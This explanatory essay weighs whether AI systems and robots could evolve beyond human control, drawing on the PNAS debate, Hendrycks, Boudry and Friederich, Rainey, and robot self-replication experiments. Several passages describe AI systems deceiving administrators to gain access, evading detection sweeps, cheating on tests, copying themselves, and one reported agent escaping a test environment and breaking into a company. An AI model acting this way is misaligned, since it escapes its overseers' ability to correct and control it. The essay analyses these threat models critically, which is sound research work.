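| Physical self-modification | Learn, reproduce and inherit differences that arise in copying | Something like an invasive species, with bodies that change slowly |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Copy and change themselves as programs | Stolen computing power, sabotage and deception, on hardware that people still run |
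| Reproduction | Learn, act and rebuild themselves, without adding to their numbers | Whatever the existing machines can do before they fail or someone stops them |

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without learning anything, but they are extremely numerous and divide quickly. Robots would be far fewer and take much longer to build, so they would depend more on learning to produce useful changes.

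Hossaini's invasive robots are a threat even though they cannot physically modify themselves. If their copying were also perfect and they passed on nothing they had learned, they would only self-replicate. They could still become very numerous, but a method that disabled one would probably keep working on the rest, because no resistant variants would arise.

Removing reproduction makes the largest difference, because the machines then cannot evolve or multiply, and an improvement in one is lost when that machine fails. They might also have one less reason to resist being switched off. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct because they "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". His argument is reassuring only if natural selection is the main source of such an instinct.

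Of the four abilities, reproduction is therefore the one that makes evolution possible, while the other three affect how fast it goes and where it can happen. The four-ability claim describes an especially dangerous combination, but a machine that couldn't learn or couldn't physically modify itself could still start an evolving population.

### Whether evolution needs a body

A program can spread on computers that people have already built, connected and powered. It can also reproduce much faster than a robot. A program that copied itself once a minute would go through 100 generations in under two hours, whereas a robot that took a month to build its successor would need more than eight years. In the earlier example of quick and slow machines, 100 generations were enough for a rare quick variant to become the most common.

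A body also makes it slower to test new variants. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post, describes a hypothetical AI system that tests billions of possibilities in moments. This is plausible for changes that a computer can check by calculation, but a new gripper has to lift real crates at some point, even if the robot first tries it in a simulator.

On the other hand, a body may help evolution continue for longer, because the physical world offers far more to exploit than the closed worlds in which artificial evolution stalled. The physical world also selects among machines without anyone having to write a scoring rule, since a robot that cannot keep its battery charged stops working.

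Experiments on evolving robots have not settled whether this advantage outweighs the delay. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* notes that researchers in this field design the replicator by hand. It describes one system of real robots with mutable genes that models death, rebirth and breeding, but an experiment with a hand-designed replicator cannot show whether robots would evolve a better way of reproducing.

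A physical body may matter more for whether people can reverse a loss of control. A program depends on power stations and chip factories, which people could shut down, though the damage would be enormous. People could lose that option if machines were able to run and repair those facilities. A program might also get people to do the work, like Butler's parasitic machines. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that an AI system doesn't need robot hands to deceive people or redirect their behaviour.

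### The case made by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry set out the argument for evolvable AI in a *PNAS* Perspective in April 2026. A Perspective makes a case without reporting a new experiment. Müller studies virus evolution, Steels is an AI and robotics researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. They call AI evolvable if its "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract in The Living Library. The evolving unit can therefore be much smaller than a machine, such as the written instructions someone gives a language model.

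Many of their breeder examples are of this kind. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions and keep those that produce better answers. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these programs rediscovered core ideas in machine learning. In each case, developers chose what counted as success.

In an ecosystem scenario, the environment sets the measure of success. According to Schmidgall and Hays, evolutionary algorithms usually select at set times and keep the population size constant, while self-replicating programs are born and die independently, so their numbers vary and they can go extinct. Tierra is one of the *PNAS* paper's examples of an ecosystem, although it ran safely inside a computer that people controlled.

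**Selfish traits.** The authors expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation to appear reliably in ecosystem scenarios, even among very simple replicators. A cheat saves resources by letting others do work for it. In the simulations in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, as in Tierra, replicators repeatedly became parasites when a mutation deleted part of their replication program. The parasites kept other features of the replicators, which might help them get past defences that distinguish a replicator's own kind from outsiders. This is good evidence that replicators will exploit one another, but it doesn't show that they will harm people.

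**Shared resources.** The paper links selfish replication to human harm through competition. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert some that people need to survive. This assumes that the population of AI systems keeps growing until it reaches those resources. Programs that could run only on badly defended computers might use up the supply of such machines long before they affected anyone's food supply.

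Machines could also harm people without competing with them directly, if a by-product of the machines' activity damaged people's surroundings. Microbes called cyanobacteria did similar harm when their photosynthesis put oxygen into the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms.

**High intelligence is not needed.** The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The authors add that people have weaknesses, including an appetite for sugar and a desire for affection that language models can already exploit. They suggest that the critical point may come when AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity, which could happen well before artificial general intelligence. This resembles von Neumann's complexity threshold. However, the rabies virus comes from a lineage that has long been evolving among animal hosts.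 Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same objection to the authors' comparison with the COVID-19 coronavirus, whose lineage had already evolved to spread among animals.

**Inherited learning and borrowed components.** Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) gives two main reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than living things. The first is that AI systems could pass on acquired traits. Developers can already store new behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model, or merge the parameters of several models. The second is that AI systems could borrow ready-made components, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it. The paper also compares this to cancer, which can exploit developmental programs already present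 in its host's genome.

These reasons for expecting speed fit poorly with the claim that high intelligence is unnecessary. A virus is simple, but it cannot look for a useful component and install it. A system that plans its own improvements has to understand a good deal about itself and its surroundings. The claim about intelligence is therefore strongest for a simple replicator with a long time to evolve, and the reasons for expecting speed are strongest for a capable system that changes quickly. Language models that can search for and write code make the second kind of system possible without human-level ability at everything.

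Planning also makes evolution less typically Darwinian. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue, in an abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that this happens as intelligent agents direct the process. They are mainly concerned with human direction, but the same applies to a machine that designs its offspring. The machine's aims would influence their traits, though selection could still favour the designs that spread best.

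The *PNAS* paper describes breeder scenarios as less likely to end in catastrophe than ecosystem scenarios. But it warns that breeding AI for greater cognitive capacity could still erode human control, which Boudry disputes. The paper also calls for human approval of AI replication.

They are also cautious about how far the process has gone. According to The Brighter Side, they consider two thresholds unresolved: people still maintain AI systems, and deployment policy still limits open-ended evolution. The second point puts too much weight on policy, since open-ended evolution has been hard to sustain even in research designed to produce it. Their most ambitious suggestion is that AI could bring about a "major transition", a rare reorganisation of life such as the move from single cells to multicellular organisms. Open Forum calls the resemblance interesting but notes that similar changes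 also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

### Why partial control can make things worse

One argument is that any control less than 100% effective selects for the ability to get around it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 machines are hard to detect. A sweep removes 99% of the ordinary machines but only 10% of the evasive ones, leaving 99 ordinary machines and 90 evasive ones, so the evasive share rises from 1% to 48%. A second sweep before any machine reproduces leaves about one ordinary machine and 81 evasive ones.

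The sweeps have removed more than 99% of the population, but the survivors are much harder to detect. Whether people have gained or lost depends on how fast the survivors multiply and how soon people find a better way to detect them.

Experience with pests shows that the choice of control also affects how quickly resistance develops. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, a paper on cancer treatment, reports a widely held view in agriculture that farmers can slow resistance by using chemicals to contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them. One reason is that surviving ordinary pests compete with resistant ones. The paper's own analysis found that containment could help in some medical situations but fail faster than standard treatment in others. So imperfect control favours escape but doesn't necessarily produce it quickly. Containment would help against machines only if the ordinary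 and evasive ones competed for something in short supply.

### Could computers be a threat without reproducing?

Bodmer (2022) claims in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* that without self-reproduction or replication, computers "can never be an existential threat to humans". His only exception is a nuclear explosion that they start unintentionally and that kills everyone. Bodmer, a geneticist who began programming in 1956, recalls a meeting where the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He thinks this is impossible unless computers learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it.

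Bodmer makes a good case that a fleet of machines that took over from people would not last unless it could make replacements or repair itself indefinitely, because machines wear out. But to threaten people's existence, machines only have to last long enough to do the damage.

The nuclear exception shows that a computer that does not reproduce can be dangerous if it controls something powerful enough. Another of Bodmer's examples also weakens his claim. He warns that people could engineer a virus to be highly virulent and spread easily, and says the danger lies in its ability to reproduce. If a computer designed such a virus and had someone make it, the computer could be dangerous without reproducing itself.

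Autonomous drones, which Bodmer also mentions, fit his claim better. A fleet that ignored its operators could kill many people, but it would shrink with every loss and eventually need new batteries and spare parts. People could regain control by surviving the attack and cutting off supplies, unless the drones had also seized the factories.

Other possible routes depend on the abilities of a single system. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable AI would try to stay running and gain power because both help with almost any goal. Another is self-improvement so fast that people have no time to respond. Bodmer says recursive self-improvement could cause problems but is not replication. That is true, but it is no reason to think the problems would be small. Boudry considers instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He also finds a sudden, permanent victory by a self-improving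 AI very implausible, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison applies better to an evolving population than to a single machine that rapidly redesigns itself.

People could also do the copying. Suppose power companies, banks and hospitals all installed the same AI system, and it then stopped following instructions. It would be as widespread as a system that had successfully copied itself. Switching it off might do so much harm that nobody would consider it an option.

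Loss of control might also come before reproduction. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that deception combined with the ability to act gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to expand their abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. For example, a deceptive system might persuade an administrator to give it access to more computers, and its copies could make it much harder to remove.

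## Can people keep AI evolution under control, as breeders do with animals?

People currently decide which AI systems to train, sell and withdraw. If those decisions keep AI evolution under control, the argument for runaway evolution fails at its third premise, that nobody decides which machines reproduce. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the decisions provide such control, because the people making them are competing with one another.

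### How competition could favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues from two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own ends with little regard for people. In more detail, the steps are:

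1. Firms and governments use many different AI agents and give them different goals and limits.
2. Developers copy the designs that do well, so successful traits carry over.
3. An agent that works unsupervised is cheaper and faster than one whose decisions a person checks, so firms that keep checking lose ground to firms that stop.
4. Agents with looser limits have more options and tend to outperform stricter ones.
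5. Agents that gain influence, or make themselves hard to switch off, stay in use for longer.
6. Once AI agents develop new agents, people have less say in what the next generation is like.

To illustrate step 4, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has an advantage whenever breaking it would be useful and nobody would notice. A manager who buys whichever agent closes the most sales could end up with the second one.

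Hendrycks thinks one careful developer would not be enough, because less careful rivals would build agents that outcompete the careful developer's. He describes a fictional exception, which he considers highly improbable, in which a single laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, employs only trustworthy researchers, and sells its system at a price that discourages others from developing their own.

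Step 4 needs the most support. If breaking a rule gains a firm *g*, the chance of getting caught is *q*, and the penalty is *F*, the breach pays on average only if *g* is greater than *q* × *F*. Suppose the gain is $10,000 and the penalty is $100,000. If inspectors catch one breach in 20, the expected penalty is $5,000, so an agent that breaks the rule earns more on average than one that follows it. If they catch one in five, the expected penalty rises to $20,000 and the agent that follows the rule does better. Competition can therefore favour either kind of agent, depending on the market. Deception is particularly important to the argument because an agent that hides its actions well lowers *q*.

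### Blind selection and breeding

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument starts from a minimal definition that also covers a farmer choosing which rams to breed, but his prediction of selfishness comes from what happens when nobody is choosing. Hendrycks sets the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

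They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations at different points in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is a property that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. Some populations evolve much as Darwin described, while others are only marginal cases. Empires, for example, grow or shrink according to their strengths but do not have clearly defined offspring. AI development differs from the typical Darwinian case in several ways:

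| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Developers also borrow from rival systems |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Often engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

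Boudry and Friederich mainly emphasize who does the selecting. They argue that an intelligent selector can change which traits survive, even if the variation is random.

The framework describes how well Darwinian theory fits a process, not how dangerous the process is. For example, borrowing between systems makes AI development less typically Darwinian, yet Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give it as one reason to expect fast evolution. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI might deceive people with catastrophic results without gradually becoming selfish, but they leave such cases aside because natural selection would not be the cause.

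Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as an alternative model. Animals are usually considered domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems so far easily meet it. Developers made GPT-5; it did not evolve from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies. Breeders made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out deceitful or domineering AI in a similar way.

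Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. Some breeders have bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly breed AI to be lethal while fully controlling its reproduction.

Breeders can also get traits they did not want, as the imaginary warehouse company did when it copied the charging habit of its busiest robot. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They use the example to argue that AI developers who don't understand their systems' inner workings are in much the same position as early breeders, and that this ignorance does not by itself favour selfishness. That seems right, but the potatoes became poisonous even though growers controlled their reproduction.

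Hendrycks could answer that competition overrides what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich offer nuclear power and aviation as counterexamples, since both became safer while firms competed. Passengers prefer safe airlines, and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In terms of the inequality above, *q* is close to 1 for a plane crash because it is hard to hide, and *F* can be large enough to destroy the company. An AI agent, however, might break a rule without leaving any obvious sign. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, which makes it harder to regulate.

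Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people control which systems get copied. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. They say this might happen by accident or because someone set up a contest between AI systems. They add that intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection, but that would not put people back in charge.

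Boudry now goes further and finds it plausible that some AI is bound to go feral eventually. He thinks such an AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, and he expects a continuing contest between attackers and defenders, as with computer viruses.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the domestication analogy in their *PNAS* paper of April 2026. Boudry responded in the same journal with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, arguing that they overstated how close AI was to dangerous Darwinian evolution. They published a reply on 2 July, and Boudry's blog post *What Does AI Want?* continued the argument. Both sides favour a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

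One objection in the April paper was that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can download, copy and alter an open-weights model, whose parameters are public. Boudry replies that crop varieties and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders. He thinks the varied preferences of many breeders make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. He is right that many people choosing is different from nobody choosing, but variety offers little protection if a single dangerous lineage can spread by itself.

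The April paper also warned that online platforms might favour AI that holds people's attention or evades filters, even if the original developer had selected for docility. Boudry compares such systems to cigarettes, which companies design to be addictive. He attributes the harm to human intentions, so this part of the dispute is mostly about whether to call the process selfish evolution.

**Testing outward behaviour.** Müller and colleagues reply that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders selected by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

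This does not address how rare the failures might be. Suppose an AI system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. A dog with a rare defect can hurt only the people near it, whereas every copy of an AI system may have the same defect. Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, although a rare failure would cause a loss of control only if it also stopped people from intervening.

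Boudry thinks apparent deception by language models mostly reflects the text they learned from. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. He adds in his blog post that deception can help an animal leave more descendants, whereas a deployed model gains nothing comparable from it. However, the argument from Müller and colleagues about leverage over people applies whether the deception evolved or came from training. If a model tricks someone into revealing a password, the password is exposed even if the model was imitating a story.

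Boudry's point matters more for evolution over many generations. If deception does not help a system get copied, selection will not make it more common, and he notes that laboratories retrain models that deceive. But they can only correct deception they detect. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich called it circular to argue that selfish AI would evolve by hiding its selfishness from its breeders, since it would already have to be selfish to do so. That is a good objection to using concealment to explain where selfishness comes from, but concealment could still explain why breeders fail to remove it.

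Boudry also maintains that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. A reader of his post objected that an agent system running on OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a reason to worry about what agents do in pursuit of a task, but it is not evidence that selection had made them selfish.

Boudry claims that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how near dangerous AI evolution is, but his blog post does not address the experiments they cite. In some, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and in others they broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry could accept the results and still think dangerous evolution is far off, because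 systems that copy themselves do not necessarily produce useful differences that later copies inherit.

Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that such precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and criticises countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that Covid itself caused far more often.

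These examples are an objection to considering only the worst outcome. They are a weaker objection to the Rio Declaration, which says that lack of full certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures", because anyone applying that wording would still have to consider costs. The ban that both sides favour could be cost-effective.

The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that AI, unlike the Covid-19 virus, has no history of evolving in the wild. The authors replied that he had misread them. They meant that people already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

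This is a different comparison, so it does not answer Boudry's objection to the first one. He also doubts that anyone could have known every route in advance, and notes that many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of a pandemic. Yet a government can restrict markets in exotic animals without predicting which virus will emerge from them. Boudry agrees that a ban would have been sensible but says it would only have reduced the risk.

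### Breeding for docility and for intelligence

Breeding may be a poor guide to controlling AI evolution because of the traits farmers select. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue, according to The Brighter Side, that larger fruit, more milk and a calmer temperament do not usually help a plant or animal escape human management. Greater cognitive ability might help AI escape it.

Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. They are good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program is only good at chess, whereas an agent that gets better at writing software, making plans and understanding people gains skills that would help it escape. It might use them because of a flaw in its training or because a malicious user told it to. Developers can select for both docility and intelligence,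 but they then depend on tests that a more intelligent system may be better at cheating on.

A farmer's control also depends on fences, feed and slow reproduction. A single lapse could matter much more with a program than with a cow, because an escaped program needs only a computer able to run it in order to reproduce, while an escaped cow needs a bull and about nine months to produce a calf. A robot that had to find parts and build a body for each copy would, like the cow, find it harder to reproduce than a program would, and it would be easier to spot.

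Domestication might still have benefits after an escape. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs remain friendlier to people than wolves are, because their ancestors were pets. Feral AI would likewise start with the traits its developers had selected.

How long it stayed docile would depend on selection. If disobedient systems began as one in 1,000 and had the same advantage as the quick machines in the earlier example, they would become the majority after about 73 generations. That would take nearly 150 years for dogs that bred every two years, but less than three months for programs that copied themselves daily.

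### When people and AI evolve together

The breeding analogy depends on people and AI remaining separate. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) considers how they might instead become parts of a single evolving unit. The complex cells of plants and animals arose in this way from two simpler microbes. One became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live alone.

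Rainey's example is a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Families would then differ in both their genes and their AI, and children would inherit both. If some combinations led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the person and the device together, even if the AI could not reproduce by itself.

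He calls the idea "ecological scaffolding", meaning that outside conditions make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have evolved a way to do so themselves. He illustrates it with an experiment on red and green strains of a bacterium, which look yellow when mixed equally. The researchers grew the mixtures in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest wells, both strains survived.

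The experiment showed that selection between groups can overcome selection within them, but the researchers had to impose selection between groups every two days. Rainey relies on theoretical models for the further claim that the partners would evolve to stay together after the outside rule ended.

Rainey describes human–AI transitions as "imminently realizable". A government could perhaps pass such a law quickly, but even ten rounds of selection would take 250 years, at 25 years per human generation. Current AI products are also a poor fit, because a company that updates a model for all its users can overwrite any differences families might have passed on. In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey treats today's language models as lasting infrastructure that may affect human evolution but does not reproduce with people as a unit. He contrasts them with inherited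 devices and with independently evolving AI that forms a partnership with humans.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, see a similar possibility in people's growing dependence on AI. For example, they observe that AI already influences how people choose partners, as heise online reports in *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they think the outcome depends on how societies govern the relationship between humans and AI. A combined human-AI individual would not necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what would make it a cognitive individual as a separate question.

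Under Rainey's imagined law, AI would still pass the test for domestication, because people would control all the copying. Yet selection could favour people who depended heavily on their devices, if they had more children than others. Over many generations, abandoning the AI might become as impractical as removing the mitochondria from a cell. Rainey warns that people might not have the controlling role in the combined unit, even though they created the AI.

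Control could also pass from most people to a few. Rainey's 2023 paper raises the possibility that a state or religious group might alter the inherited algorithms to influence behaviour. Each family would then copy its own device, but whoever wrote the algorithms would steer what it taught.

Businesses might go through a similar process much faster than families would. Rainey suggests in his 2026 paper that a firm could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, then copy that system to start new firms like the original. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful descendants, and those firms might keep the employees who best followed the AI's instructions. The owners could approve every new firm and still find it hard to change course, because a firm that gave its employees more say might lose business to one that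 did not.

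## How close are robots to rebuilding and reproducing themselves?

People still control how robots multiply, mostly because no robot can build another without a lot of help. In nearly every physical experiment, people supplied the robots with finished motors, batteries and computer chips. The experiments differ in what else people did and in whether a new robot inherited anything from an old one.

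### Copying from ready-made parts

The simplest self-copying devices only join parts that someone else has made. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes an early example, the Penrose machine, which consisted of two kinds of wooden block that interlocked to form chains when shaken. According to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a later robot made of Lego followed lines on the ground to find four pre-assembled subsystems and fitted them together into a working copy of itself. The copy's controller already contained the program, so the parent did not have to pass it on.

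In 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University built a self-copying robot from identical motorised cubes called Molecubes, which gripped one another with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up loose cubes that people had placed at fixed spots, and stacked them into a second tower of four. This took about two and a half minutes, and the new tower could do the same. But Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Evolution* that these robots could not evolve, because they had no genetic description and each copy was identical to its parent, so this was self-replication rather than reproduction.

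Researchers at MIT went further in 2022 with a design that uses the same small units, or "voxels", for both the robots and the structures they build. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* describes a basic robot that crawls like an inchworm over a lattice of voxels, carrying one unit at a time. It can assemble another robot like itself, or a larger one that can carry more. Assembly is awkward even with ready-made units, because magnets hold the parts to the lattice and a robot cannot build its child lying flat and then lift it upright. It has to build the child outwards from a gripper already anchored to the lattice. The units include complete control and power modules, and the child has no instructions of its own that could differ from its parent's.

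Living cells don't need manufactured parts because they carry their own energy and means of moving. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that clusters of frog cells could self-replicate. The clusters swam by beating tiny hairs on their surface. In a dish of loose frog cells, they pushed the cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters. The process usually ended after a round or two, and it depended on the researchers adding loose cells.

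The team then used an evolutionary search in simulation to find a better shape for the parent. Their earlier paper, *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), had shown that shapes evolved this way could behave much as predicted when made from frog cells. The search suggested a C-shaped parent, which kept the process going for more rounds. But the researchers had to cut the C shape by hand, and the offspring were ordinary spheres. Because the offspring did not inherit the shape, natural selection could not have made it more common.

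### Evolving robots that cannot build

Other researchers studied heredity first and used a separate machine to build the robots. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved designs for simple crawling robots made of bars, actuators and artificial neurons. The designs that crawled furthest in simulation left the most descendants. A 3D printer made the bodies of the best designs, people added the motors, and the finished robots moved much as they had in simulation. The evolution happened entirely on a computer, so no physical robot was the parent of another.

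In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) tested every design in the real world instead. Their "mother robot", built in Zurich and Cambridge, was an ordinary industrial arm equipped with a gripper and hot glue. It made small crawling robots from two kinds of cube. The larger contained a motor, battery, small controller and Bluetooth link, and the smaller was a plain block of wood.

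Each child had a genome of one to five genes, and each gene gave the instructions for adding one cube: which kind to pick, how to turn it, where to glue it, and how its motor should move. Because the genome was a building recipe, the arm could carry it out directly. The cycle then ran as follows:

1. The arm built ten children, one after another, and placed each in a testing area.
2. An overhead camera measured how far the child crawled in a few seconds.
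3. People took the child apart and cleaned the glue off the cubes.
4. A program kept the genomes of the fastest children and made new ones by changing genes at random or joining parts of two genomes.
5. The arm built the next ten children from the new set of genomes.

Each of the five runs lasted ten generations, for a total of 500 designs. In one run, the average speed of the three fastest children rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second. Some gains came from adjusting a design, and others from new body shapes and ways of moving.

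The runs also showed how the builder limits what can evolve. The arm could lift no more than 550 grams, which allowed at most three motorised cubes, and a half-built robot had to stand up by itself. A checking program rejected designs that broke such rules, including about 19% of mutated genomes with one gene and 55% of those with three. Longer genomes were therefore harder to change without breaking a rule. In four of the five runs, a single body type took over the population, much as programs in artificial worlds often converge on one type.

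People helped most with the building in the fifth run, where a person held unstable robots in place while the arm worked on them. This run also produced the widest range of bodies, and successful new ones were still appearing in its last generation. Brodbeck and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the relaxed stability rule. The run also started from designs that had already done well and used more mutation, which may have contributed. In a calculation on 1.25 million random genomes, however, removing the stability rule more than doubled the diversity of bodies the arm could in theory make, which supports their explanation.

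The child robots inherited differences that affected their success, so they met the conditions for evolution. But they could not build anything themselves. The arm that built them played the role of von Neumann's constructor, and because it was not part of the robots, mutations could not change it.

### Birth, infancy and mature life

A robot born with its legs in different places from its parents' cannot simply reuse the software that made them walk, so Eiben's group made learning part of the robot's life cycle. Nitschke and Eiben's *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* describes this cycle, the "Triangle of Life", which runs from a robot's conception to the conception of its offspring. At birth, a facility builds the robot from a new genome. During infancy the robot practises the skills it needs, and the system removes any robot that fails to learn them. The rest become adults that can have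 offspring, and either they or an overseer choose their mates.

Researchers have built parts of this cycle. In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, robots with genomes produced offspring, which joined their parents in the same arena. Neither these robots nor the mother robot's children had sensors. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between four universities in the UK and the Netherlands, added sensors and removed the need for people to assemble the robots. Its robot arms collect body parts from 3D printers, take chips, batteries, sensors and motors from a store, and put them together. Software is then loaded onto the new robot's processor.

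The project also plans to evolve a virtual population alongside the physical one, using the same genetic code. A physical robot could then mate with a simulated one, and the faster virtual evolution would save time and materials. Still, Nitschke and Eiben judged that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. The full cycle is still a plan, and even if it works, the facility will build the new robots rather than the robots building them themselves.

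### Growing and repairing

Robots can change their own bodies without reproducing. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University that grow by absorbing loose parts or other robots. The basic part is the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43 and has a magnet at each end. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, six links joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which let it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

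The robots could also replace a failed part. A link with a low battery contracts and lets go of its neighbours. In one test, a tetrahedron dropped its dead walking stick, which rolled down the slope, and then picked up a new one. The closest the project came to one robot producing another was a test in which a tetrahedron on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links so that they could join into a second tetrahedron.

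Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as growth in which a robot receives only energy and robot parts from outside, with no physical help except from robots made of the same parts. Their machines met that definition, but a person steered them from a keyboard in every physical trial. The links had no sensors for finding one another. The team also adjusted a ledge, an obstacle and the carpet over 37 attempts at folding a tetrahedron. The assisted version took 61 trials to develop, and after the last adjustment it worked three times in ten.

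The team simulated 2,000 runs of random movement, each 20 minutes long, to find out how often the shapes would form without a skilled operator. The flat shape formed in 44% of runs and the tetrahedron in none. The team infers that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, and therefore that the links could grow even by moving randomly. That may be true, but the simulations give little indication of how long growth would take, because zero successes in 2,000 runs is consistent with a rate of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

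Learning is further advanced in robots whose bodies stay the same. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that learned a model of its own body. It kept several candidate models of how its parts fitted together and chose movements that would show which were wrong. It then used the best model to work out how to walk, and after losing part of a leg it revised the model and found a new gait. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of simulated gaits before any damage occurred. When a leg broke, the robot used the collection to choose what to try, and it could find a gait that worked in under two minutes.

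*Physical AI* notes that both robots recovered a lost ability rather than gaining a new one. Neither changed its hardware. To change its hardware based on experience, a robot would have to work out that its body was the problem. The survey gives the example of a robot that handles soft objects but whose sensors cannot detect how it is touching them. More practice would not help, so the robot would need to propose a new sensor, test whether it was useful, and learn to use it. None of the studies the survey reviews shows a robot doing this.

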